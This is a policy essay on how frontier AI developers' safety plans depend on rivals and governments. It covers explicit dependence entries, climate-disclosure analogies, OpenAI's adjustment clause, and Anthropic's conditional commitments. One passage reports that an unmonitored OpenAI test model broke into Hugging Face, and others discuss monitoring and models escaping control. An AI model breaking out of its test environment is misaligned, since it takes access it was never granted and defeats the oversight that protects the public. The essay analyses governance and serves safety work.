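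Passive verbs are a good place to start, because they let a writer leave out who acts. In the row on automated research, "security requirements would be calibrated" to the strongest attackers outside the regime, but it is unclear who would calibrate them. If each developer does it alone, a careless one can decide that a weak regime is credible and spend less on security. Rewriting each passive sentence to name who acts is tedious, but it reveals a dependence whenever the only possible subject is a competitor or a government.

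"Industry" causes the opposite problem, since it names a subject, but one that can't act. Anthropic believes its recommendations would manage the risks adequately "if implemented across the AI industry". A reader should replace the word with a list of companies and check whether the list includes Chinese developers, or a company that lets anyone download its model weights. Each company may be a separate dependence, though the plan may be able to do without some of them. "Society", "the world" and "the international community" should be replaced with specific actors in the same way.

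Timelines often assume a lead over competitors. Dewar recalls that in 1987 his team found that proposed Army doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would stay ahead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The Army then changed the doctrine to address the importance of keeping that lead. In a safety plan, the sign is usually a period set aside for safety work with no mention of competitors. A developer can see how big a lead its plan needs by writing next to each stage what the nearest competitor could have built by the end of it.

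A threshold that a developer defines relative to its rivals changes when the rivals change. In the row on automated research, Anthropic writes that it broadly expects to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk. It could still do so if every company, including Anthropic, became less safe. The row's trigger may have a similar weakness, because it refers to the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without making clear whether these are Anthropic's or the whole field's. If they are the whole field's, a breakthrough at a rival could help trigger the row, and a slowdown at rivals could delay it even if Anthropic's own research sped up.

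If everyone at the company shares an assumption, the plan's wording may show no trace of it, and these checks will then miss it. Dewar recommends showing the finished list to someone with a different perspective, who often adds an assumption that had seemed too obvious to write down. Dewar also recommends admitting that the list contains only the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of.

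That requires a company to show somebody its list of assumptions. As Iley and Bil note, Dewar accepted that an organisation may keep its assumptions among its planners and decision-makers if disclosure would put it at a disadvantage. For example, a developer might reasonably not tell competitors how large it thinks its lead is. It has less excuse for hiding that the plan depends on having a lead, and if the plan's timeline doesn't mention rivals, an outsider should assume that the plan depends on one.

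## Writing a dependence so that others can check it

A developer can identify a dependence in its plan but state it too vaguely for anyone to show that it has failed. For example, "We expect responsible actors to cooperate" leaves out who must act, what they must do and by when.

A complete entry for a dependence states who must act, what they must do and by when. It gives the developer's estimate of how likely they are to do it, with reasons. It also states what the developer is doing to bring the action about, how anyone would notice if it didn't happen, and what the developer would do in that case.

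The actor named in a dependence should be the person or body that can make the decision, so "the US government" is too broad if the plan needs an order from one agency or a vote in Congress. The action should be something an outsider can see done or not done. "Slow down" is too vague for that, but an outsider with access to the company's records could check "start no training run larger than your largest so far". The deadline should be the last date on which the action would still help, which is often not the date the developer hopes for.

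The entry below is for an invented developer, Company A. The company's plan depends on its two closest rivals joining a six-month limit on training while it finishes some safety research.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who must act | The chief executives of Company B and Company C |
| What they must do | Sign the limit, then start no training run that uses more computing power than their company's largest run so far |
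| By when | Sign by 1 March 2027 and keep to the limit from 1 April to 30 September 2027 |
| How likely, and why | 40 percent that both do it (range 20 to 60). Both have said in public that they would slow down if others did. Neither has agreed to a date, and C has promised its investors a larger model by the summer. |
| How we would notice a failure | A missing signature on 1 March. After that, a report from government inspectors (see separate entry) or, if there are no inspectors, a new model that the limit should have ruled out. Our head of policy checks every month and reports to the board. |
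| What we are doing about it | We have sent both companies a draft and offered to open our own records to inspectors first. We will announce on 1 March who has signed. |
| What we will do otherwise | We switch to our fallback on 2 March, or within a week of learning that either company has broken the limit. We also lower our published chance of a safe outcome to 50 percent. |

If B and C haven't replied by 2 March, their silence counts as a refusal, so Company A can't wait indefinitely. Because Company A gives reasons for its 40 percent figure, a reader can check what C told its investors and argue that the figure is too high, which would be impossible with the number alone. The inspectors need a separate entry because a government has to send them, and it might not do so even if both companies keep their word.

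### From single entries to an overall chance

Suppose Company A's plan gives a 90 percent chance of a safe outcome if its rivals match it and a government verifies this, and 50 percent otherwise. The company puts the probability of matching at 0.4 and the probability of verification, given matching, at 0.5. Both conditions hold with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the overall chance of a safe outcome is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50, or 58 percent. If the company advertised its plan as 90 percent safe, it would be ignoring the 80 percent chance that at least one condition fails.

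| Assumption changed | Chance that both conditions hold | Overall chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 58% |
| Matching is 20% likely | 10% | 54% |
| Matching is 60% likely | 30% | 62% |
| Verification is certain if rivals match | 40% | 66% |
| The fallback gives 60% instead of 50% | 20% | 66% |

Making the fallback ten points safer helps as much as making verification certain, because Company A expects to need the fallback four times out of five. A developer that hadn't written these probabilities down could easily miss this and put all its effort into diplomacy.

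Nobody can estimate a rival's behaviour precisely, but the imprecision makes little difference in this example. If the chance of matching is anywhere in Company A's range of 20 to 60 percent, the overall chance is between 54 and 62 percent, well below 90.

Getting the structure right is more important. The probability of verification has to be conditional on rivals matching, since a government is presumably more willing to send inspectors to companies that have agreed to let them in. The word "otherwise" also covers two different situations, one where rivals don't match and one where they match but no government verifies it. In the second, the chance of a safe outcome might be 65 percent instead of 50, which would raise the overall figure to 61. The number of dependences also matters a lot. If a plan has five, each 80 percent likely and independent of the others, they all hold only about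 a third of the time.

### What climate policy already asks for

Companies that promise to cut their greenhouse gas emissions have a similar problem. A manufacturer can switch to electric furnaces, but it can't control how the national grid generates electricity. Many publish a transition plan, which sets out how they will adapt to a low-carbon economy, and standard-setters already ask them to state what those plans depend on.

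The International Sustainability Standards Board writes standards for what companies tell investors. Its *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) requires a company with a transition plan to disclose the plan's key assumptions and the "dependencies on which the entity's transition plan relies". The company must also report its progress on plans it disclosed in earlier years. When it tests its strategy against climate scenarios, it must disclose what it assumed about climate policy where it operates.

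IFRS S2 also lets a company report a financial effect as a range instead of a single figure. If the uncertainty is so high that a figure would be useless, the company may leave it out, but it must then explain why and describe the effect in words. A developer that is reluctant to state a figure such as 40 percent could follow the same rule for its dependences.

*Disclosing information about an entity's climate-related transition, including information about transition plans* (2025), non-binding guidance from the IFRS Foundation, defines dependencies as critical factors and conditions for carrying out a company's transition plan. The term covers more than dependence on a competitor or government, with examples including the company's own workers, water supplies and technology for removing emissions. The guidance lists government policy under "key assumptions" instead, so a reader has to check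 both headings to learn what a company expects of governments. According to the guidance, IFRS S2 does not require a company to have a transition plan. A similar rule for AI would therefore burden only the developers that had written a plan, unless something else required the rest to write one.

The UK government set up the Transition Plan Taskforce to produce more detailed recommendations. Its *Explore the Disclosure Recommendations* (2024) has an element on key assumptions and external factors, which comes closer to what an AI developer needs. Under it, a company should disclose its assumptions and the external factors it depends on, what they imply for the plan's aims, and when it expects them to occur, so that readers can understand what happens to the plan if an assumption fails.

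The company should also disclose whether its financial statements reflect the same assumptions. This would be a good test for AI developers. If Company A's safety plan assumes a six-month limit on training, but its forecasts for investors include sales of a larger model starting halfway through, it evidently doesn't expect the limit to happen. In climate policy, few companies seem ready for this kind of comparison. The TPI Centre's *Publicly-listed companies lack credible climate transition plans* (2025) reports that 98 percent of the more than 2,000 listed companies it covers had not disclosed plans to shift capital away from carbon-intensive assets or to align their spending with their long-term climate goals.

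Company A's entry gives a probability and names the official or business that has to act. A company can satisfy both IFRS S2 and the Taskforce's element without doing either.

### How well companies and countries have done it

*Transition Plan Project 2024* (Wigg, Torciano et al., 2025) reviewed the plans of 12 companies belonging to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative, a group that promotes corporate climate action. It counted a topic as covered if the plan mentioned it at all, and poor disclosure of dependencies was still one of the five main gaps. The sample is small, and most of the plans were first attempts. But these companies had chosen to join a climate initiative, so the average company probably does worse.

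The problem was mostly vagueness. One company said that cleaning up the electricity grid could be a challenge for its targets. Wigg and colleagues wanted it to name what was limiting its use of clean power, such as complex permits or a lack of long-distance connections. Another plan relied on the spread of regenerative farming without explaining what would lead farmers to adopt it, such as training or continued support payments. An AI developer makes the same mistake when it writes only that international coordination will be important.

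Larger studies have looked at how complete the plans are, but not specifically at dependences. CDP, which collects environmental data from companies, found that 15 percent of those disclosing to it in 2025 covered at least 16 of its 23 indicators for a transition plan. *International practices in climate transition plan reporting* (2025) examined 150 large firms and found that UK and EU firms were more likely to produce a plan. This is consistent with official pressure helping, though investors there may also expect more.

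Countries have tried something closer to a conditional promise between rivals. After the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, Australia offered to cut its emissions to at least 3 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, and to as much as 23 percent below depending on other countries' commitments, according to Scientific American's *Majority of world's countries miss Copenhagen Accord deadline*. The European Union offered a 20 percent cut, or 30 percent if other countries also acted. This format lets a reader see the least that each party will do and how much more it might do.

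The conditions were much less clear. In April 2011, after the offers had been made, Climate Action Tracker (2011), which follows national climate pledges, still listed "What are the exact conditions under which conditional targets apply?" as an open question. The EU kept its target at 20 percent. Without an exact condition, it is hard to say whether the EU broke a promise or the others had failed to do enough.

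The 2015 Paris Agreement kept the split between conditional and unconditional pledges, but most of the conditions concern support rather than matching. Pauw, Castro and colleagues report in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (2020) that most developing countries make their contributions conditional on finance, technology or training from abroad. A summary of this research, Climate Policy's *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (2019), counts 136 such pledges and finds that countries often defined the conditions poorly. Developed countries had promised to mobilise $100 billion a year. Even if all of it had gone to these pledges, it would have covered only about 23 percent of the partly conditional ones.

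There doesn't seem to be a good count of how many conditional climate pledges later took effect or were kept. Producing one would be difficult because someone would first have to decide what each condition meant. The climate record is therefore better evidence that vague conditions are hard to check than that conditional promises fail.

### What AI law requires

Existing AI rules require developers to publish a good deal, but apparently not how their safety plans depend on competitors and governments. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, is a useful guide to two of these rules because it marks which passages come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and which from California's SB 53. Its eight parts cover risk assessment, safeguards, standards for evaluations, monitoring after release, reports on each model,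 responsibility inside the company, transparency and updates. None is devoted to what the developer expects of competitors or governments.

METR warns that its example may not fully comply with either set of rules, so the omission is good but not conclusive evidence that neither set requires such a statement. The example also doesn't draw on New York's RAISE Act, so a developer covered by that law would have to check it separately.

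Two provisions in the example come fairly close to stating a dependence that others can check. The developer publishes a forecast of when its models will reach higher levels of risk, though only of its own progress. It also repeats its full risk assessment when the assumptions behind its decision to accept a risk change materially. If that decision relied on a rival's restraint, the developer should do a new assessment when the restraint ends. But an outsider could insist on one only if the developer had written the assumption down.

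Other actors' behaviour does affect one of the duties in the example. The requirement for strong security does not apply to a model weaker than those anyone can already download, so it could lapse if another company released the weights of a stronger model. The developer can apply this rule without predicting what competitors will do.

Outside assessors have gone a little further than the law. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria. One of its questions is whether there is a clear causal path, based on reasonable assumptions, from the framework's measures to an acceptable level of risk. It also suggests that independent experts challenge the key assumptions. Graders and experts can't do this properly unless the developer discloses its assumptions about rivals.

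### Three objections to being explicit

A developer could use a written dependence as an excuse. If Company A has announced that it needs B and C to sign, it can blame them when its own safety work goes badly. Wigg and colleagues noticed this risk in climate plans, where a general description of an obstacle can look like an attempt to shift responsibility. They recommended being more specific, which should work here too. Company A's entry lists what it promised to do to win the others over and what it promised to do if they refused, so a reader can check whether it kept those promises. A developer that has written nothing can still blame its rivals afterwards, and it can pick whichever of their actions suits it best.

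Even with a specific condition, a company could promise something very generous knowing that the condition will never be met. Stating the probability that the condition will be met helps, because readers can then discount a promise that is only 5 percent likely to take effect. If a company regularly gives high probabilities to conditions that are then not met, others can hold that record against it.

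The second objection is that negotiators have good reasons not to reveal their next-best option. If Company A reveals that it would remain very cautious even if nobody joined it, B and C may decide to let it bear the burden alone. If it reveals that it badly needs government inspectors, the government may ask for something in return.

How much a developer loses by writing an explicit entry depends on which game it is in. In a stag hunt, where everyone does best if all are cautious, B and C mainly need to know exactly what Company A wants and whether it means it. An explicit entry gives them that. In a prisoner's dilemma, B and C would use whatever they learned to free-ride, so the objection to an explicit entry is much stronger.

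Some evidence from climate policy suggests that conditional offers have less bargaining power than the people making them hope. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments with more than 10,000 people in large carbon-emitting countries. In one, the researchers told participants about a hypothetical pledge by a foreign country and asked how far their own country should cut emissions. Conditional pledges made no difference. Only an unconditional pledge that went beyond what the participant already wanted raised the answer, and only slightly. In another experiment, participants were less supportive of giving aid to poorer countries that attached conditions to weak pledges, perhaps because they took the conditions as a sign that those countries weren't serious.

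Members of the public differ a lot from the board of an AI company, which has commercial reasons to care what its rivals do. Still, the survey result suggests that a developer should worry less about losing the leverage of a vague conditional offer, and should pair any conditional promise with a substantial unconditional one.

A developer can also keep part of an entry private. It could publish who must act, what they must do and by when, and show its full fallback only to an auditor. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes audits by a third party with access to confidential information. The public would then have to trust the auditor's opinion of the fallback, which is worse than seeing the fallback itself but better than not knowing that the dependence exists.

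The third objection is that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. In the earlier stag hunt, caution without a deal made sense only if the rival was more than two-thirds likely to be cautious. When B reads that Company A puts the chance of B being cautious at 40 percent, B can work out that A won't hold back first. B then has less reason to hold back, and the chance may fall to 10 percent.

But Company A offers to hold back once both rivals have signed, so B doesn't have to rely on A's guess. B does need to know how likely A is to keep its word after that, and A can state this in the same entry. Withholding the guess wouldn't make B confident, since B can already see that C has promised investors a larger model. With governments, disclosure may even help. Wigg and colleagues argue that a company that specifies what it needs gives policymakers a clear signal to act on. For example, an agency that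 learns in December that a plan needs inspectors by April can at least start hiring them.

The objection has some force against publishing a separate probability for each rival, since most chief executives would dislike reading that a competitor expects them to cheat. Company A could instead publish only three figures, which are 90 percent if both conditions hold, 50 percent if either fails, and 58 percent overall. Readers could work out from these that the company sees a 20 percent chance of both conditions holding, because 58 is a fifth of the way from 50 to 90. They couldn't tell whether it doubts its rivals or the government.

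## Clauses that relax safeguards when competitors do less

The adjustment clause is probably the most common way for a published framework to depend on competitors. OpenAI has a fairly detailed one in section 4.3 of the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025.

### What OpenAI's clause allows

OpenAI's framework tracks three areas in which AI could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

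The clause applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and doesn't have safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It could then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
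- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Press reports have quoted a looser version of the clause. Fortune (2025) attributed to the framework a sentence that ends "we may adjust our requirements", but that sentence comes from the blog post that announced the framework, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The post gives the conditions in its next sentence, so quoting the first alone makes the clause sound more permissive than it is. The framework is more permissive than the post in one respect, because a rival's unreleased system could also trigger the clause, while the post mentions only a rival that "releases" a dangerous system.

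The clause has a reasonably clear trigger but lacks other parts of a complete entry for a dependence. It doesn't specify what counts as rigorous confirmation, whether the public hears about the change before or after it happens, or how big an increase in risk is "meaningful". It also has no provision for restoring the safeguards if the competitor later improves its own.

Confirmation may be the hardest part. If a competitor lets anyone download its model, OpenAI can test the safeguards itself. OpenAI would need inside information to check a system that a competitor uses only internally. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company that doesn't know this can't rigorously confirm much about its rivals' internal safeguards.

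The framework also has an easier way for competitors' behaviour to affect a decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards for a release are good enough. Under section 4.2, the factors it considers include the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. A careless competitor could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without anyone invoking the adjustment clause or meeting its conditions. Outsiders might find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it can redact or summarise what it publishes. If OpenAI intends section 4.2 to work only together with the clause, it should add that to the text.

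### Whether the clause is still in force

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also found that another model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which could mean a new version of the framework or additional rules alongside the current one.

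OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by late November 2026, so the clause probably still stands. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. In that framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include an updated specification of how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

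In 2026, OpenAI mostly slowed down for safety rather than using the clause to relax its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own safety standards. This is some evidence that OpenAI won't rush to use the clause. But these pauses followed an embarrassing accident, and the clause is more likely to matter when OpenAI is losing customers to a less careful competitor.

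A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, may limit how far the company can relax its safeguards. It explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It leaves the Preparedness Framework in place but has no adjustment clause of its own. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable levels" until it has reduced that risk. California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI could not justify releasing such a model just by pointing to a competitor. How much this protects the public depends on what OpenAI considers acceptable, and the document gives no overall figure.

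The same document commits OpenAI to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If OpenAI accepts a risk partly because a competitor's model is already available, it should include that reason in the record, because the competitor might withdraw the model.

### Fixed and marginal baselines

A developer that asks how much risk its model adds must choose a baseline for comparison. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared a fixed historical baseline, which is the set of tools people had in a particular year, with a marginal-risk baseline, which is whatever tools they have now, including competitors' models.

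Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 20 percent can do it with a competitor's free model, and 25 percent can do it with a developer's new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools (the fixed baseline) but only five over the competitor's model (the marginal baseline). If the developer requires strong safeguards for any model that adds at least ten points, the new model needs them under the fixed baseline but not under the marginal one.

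OpenAI uses both kinds. Its High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and its High threshold for self-improvement compares OpenAI's researchers with their own 2024 baseline. A competitor's release therefore can't change whether an OpenAI model crosses these thresholds, but it can change how strong the safeguards have to be afterwards, through section 4.2 or the adjustment clause. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the lowest level of cyber risk includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", so that level covers more capable help as free models improve.

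A fixed baseline allows comparisons between models over several years, but it gets harder to use with time. A proper trial in 2026 would need a control group limited to the tools of 2021, and even an ordinary web search now returns answers written by AI. A fixed baseline also can't show how much safer the world would be if the developer withheld its model. A marginal baseline is better for that, but it favors whoever releases second.

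Several companies define their risk thresholds by comparison with what is already available. Under its February 2025 framework, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools and information, including models that anyone can download. Amazon's framework, from the same month, covers models that give material help with weapons beyond what public research and existing tools provide. Meta's, also from that month, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, that wording would no longer cover a model once a competitor released its equal.

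Thresholds like these can have the same effect as an adjustment clause, because the same model now counts as less dangerous without the company relaxing the rule. This can also happen with less publicity, since OpenAI's clause requires an announcement.

Other companies' texts differ more. In August 2025, xAI set a limit that does not depend on competitors. Its model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests it is meant to refuse. Google DeepMind dropped its sentence about other organisations' adoption between versions 2 and 3 of its framework. Companies revise these documents often, so anyone assessing one should check the version now in force.

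### How permitted risk can climb

A rule that caps only the added risk can allow total risk to grow without limit. Suppose three developers each have a system with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and all follow the rule that a new system may be at most two percentage points riskier than the riskiest system on the market.

Company A releases a system with a 3 percent risk. Company B may then release one at 5 percent and Company C one at 7 percent, after which A may replace its system with one at 9 percent. The last column below assumes, as in the earlier examples, that the systems fail independently.

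| | A's system | B's system | C's system | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| After one release each | 3% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| After two releases each | 9% | 11% | 13% | 30% |
| After three releases each | 15% | 17% | 19% | 43% |

Every release complies with the rule, and each company can truthfully say that its system is only slightly riskier than one already on sale. If each company releases a new system every four months, the whole increase takes a year. If all the companies had measured the two points from the original 1 percent, no system could have gone above 3 percent and the total would have stayed below 9 percent.

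OpenAI's clause is stricter than this rule because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than its competitor's. But the clause could still push risk above the level of the worst developer, because better safeguards don't guarantee lower risk. A much more capable model with slightly better safeguards could easily be more dangerous than the competitor's model.

Developers may also underestimate their own risk. If each company tries to be one percentage point safer than its riskiest rival but underestimates its own risk by three points, its actual risk can be two points higher than the rival's, which is the rule in the table. This error seems likely, because a company knows how hard it has worked on its own safeguards and may know little about anyone else's. The promise to share information is therefore an important part of OpenAI's clause, provided the information is good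 enough for an outsider to check the comparison.

The condition that overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase should also stop risk from rising with each adjustment. It might fail if OpenAI judged each change separately, because an increase of two percentage points could look small each time. A drafter can fix this by limiting the total of all adjustments since a given date. For example, a company could promise that competitors' behaviour will never lead it to accept more than two percentage points of risk above its level on 1 January 2027. Once it reached that limit, it could not accept more risk in response to competitors, even if they relaxed their safeguards further.

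### When a competitor's system is a good reason

The case for adjustment clauses is that withholding a system adds little safety when an equivalent is already available. Suppose anyone can download a model that excels at finding software flaws. If another company trains its model to refuse the same tasks, most attackers will use the downloadable one, and the refusals will mainly inconvenience people who want to repair their own software. A developer in this position is right to ask what its safeguards still achieve.

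The added risk depends on how closely the free model substitutes for the second company's model. Suppose ten people want to carry out an attack, and eight of them would find the free model and get it to work. If the second company drops its safeguards, the other two can attack as well, which raises the number of attackers by a quarter. The free model makes the added risk much smaller but does not eliminate it.

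The substitute also has to stay available. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a competitor that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards later, or a government can require them. A system that a competitor has built but not released gives the public no help, so the word "develop" in OpenAI's clause is hard to defend on these grounds.

The argument mostly fails for loss of control, because a competitor's system and one's own could both escape. In the earlier example, the competitor's risk of 10 percent and the cautious developer's risk of 2 percent made a total of 11.8 percent. If the cautious developer relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 9 percent, the total rises to 18.1 percent, even though that developer is still safer than its competitor.

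In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The break-in would have done just as much damage if every other company had also left its models unmonitored. OpenAI has since made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable training runs. The system samples every token (the small pieces of text a model produces), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost. A competitor that skips such monitoring saves a lot of money, so OpenAI will be under pressure to drop it too, but the competitor's choice doesn't make OpenAI's models any less likely to escape.

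A developer's own risk of losing control matters less in the extreme case where a competitor's system is very likely to cause a catastrophe. If that likelihood were 90 percent, raising the developer's own risk from 2 to 9 percent would increase the total risk by only 0.7 percentage points. But a developer that believed this should be doing everything it could to get the competitor stopped, and if it succeeded, its own 9 percent risk would matter a great deal.

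Self-improvement raises a similar problem. OpenAI worries that AI research could speed up so much that its current oversight could no longer identify and reduce new risks. If a competitor's research is also speeding up, that doesn't help OpenAI oversee its own research. Even so, the adjustment clause covers self-improvement on the same terms as biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI could easily write a narrower clause, because its framework already separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own initiative. The clause could apply only to safeguards against malicious users, and only when the public can already get an equivalent system that nobody can withdraw. OpenAI would then keep its monitoring and containment at full strength whatever its competitors did.

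## Separating what one company will do from what the industry must do

OpenAI's clause lets it lower a safeguard after a competitor has done less. Anthropic used to have a similar clause, but in 2026 it removed from its promises the safeguards it thought it could not achieve alone and published them as recommendations to the whole industry.

Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. This is probably the fullest attempt any developer has published to state what depends on others. The newest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the latest dated entry on the company's policy page in mid-November was a risk report from August.

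Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do from what the industry must do because the total risk depends on several developers, which creates a collective action problem. It adds that the world could be less safe if one developer paused alone, which is true only under the conditions worked out earlier.

### One row of the table

The row on automated research is one of four in its table. The row on novel chemical and biological weapons most clearly shows how Anthropic's own plan (middle column) differs from its recommendation to the industry (right column).

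A model reaches the threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities design and use a weapon as damaging as COVID-19 without recruiting a top specialist. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists.

Anthropic's own plan at that point is to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of its models. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic has applied to its relevant models since May 2025. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and controls against theft of model weights. Anthropic will also identify the most likely routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them.

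The recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody will become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Even well-funded and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to succeed. As in the row on automated research, this would probably require security at around RAND's SL4.

The threat in the row on novel weapons is a well-funded team, and Anthropic plans to meet it with safeguards that it first built against people with modest resources. In the row on existing weapons, where the attacker may have only an undergraduate science degree, Anthropic writes that it expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously. It doesn't say this about novel weapons, so a reader can reasonably infer that Anthropic doesn't expect to meet its own standard there unless others help.

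Anthropic has already revised this threshold once. In February's version 3.0, a model reached it by significantly helping a team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19, but the model has to replace the specialist. A competitor that had copied the February wording would now be using a different test from Anthropic's.

As an entry describing a dependence, the row is about half complete. It states what others must do, and the middle column works as a fallback because Anthropic plans to do those things anyway. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists ways it will try to get the others to act, such as setting an example and lobbying. But it doesn't name any company or government, set a date, or estimate how likely they are to act.

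The middle column is also less firm than it looks. Anthropic describes it as what it expects to achieve whatever others do, but some of the items come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding vulnerabilities in its chemical and biological classifiers that was at least as good as all its outside bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal belongs in the middle column because it required nothing from rivals or governments, though Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

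### Three promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains conditional commitments for three scenarios. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it has one | It no longer believes it has a significant lead |
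| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does | One such competitor can't make the argument, or the evidence is too weak |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | The safeguard would cost Anthropic more, and it need not delay anything in any case |

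Anthropic's promise about being in the lead is easier to end than to trigger. It applies only if the company has clear evidence, but ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic needs ten months of safety work, its nearest rival is four months behind, and it considers a one-month lead insignificant. If the rival keeps up its pace, Anthropic would delay for three months and could then go ahead with seven months of the work undone.

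Anthropic may never have to delay. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If a competitor four months behind counts as one that will "soon" have such a model, the scenario doesn't apply. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant".

The word "every" creates a different weakness in the promise about strong competitors, because a single careless developer near the frontier frees Anthropic from having to match even the careful ones. Also, if two developers adopt the promise before either has strong safeguards, each will be waiting for evidence about the other, so both can keep their word indefinitely without improving anything. In a stag hunt, a promise like this helps preserve joint caution once it exists but doesn't create it. A common start date, like the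 one in Company A's entry, would solve this.

General upleveling is roughly the reverse of an adjustment clause, because a competitor's better safeguard can require Anthropic to improve its own. If a rival's new monitoring system adds 10 percent to its computing costs and would add about the same to Anthropic's, Anthropic has to try to match it, but it can decline if its own costs would rise 30 percent. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, welcomed this promise and hoped other companies would copy it (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). General upleveling is the most useful of the three at present because it doesn't require anyone to have a highly capable model.

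The other two may soon matter, though. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

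It is unclear whether this brings Appendix A into force. The company can meet the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, but "highly capable" describes a single model. The scenario in which Anthropic leads also covers a model that it "will imminently develop", and the filing doesn't identify these future models or give dates for them. Zinner says Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications".

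### Close rivals with weak safeguards

The three scenarios omit what is probably the most likely case, in which a competitor is a few months behind and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead, its competitors are not all careful, and the careless one has no better safeguard for Anthropic to copy. The scenarios also omit the case in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, because both promises to delay require good evidence. This gap is odd, since Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because careful developers might pause while careless ones pushed ahead.

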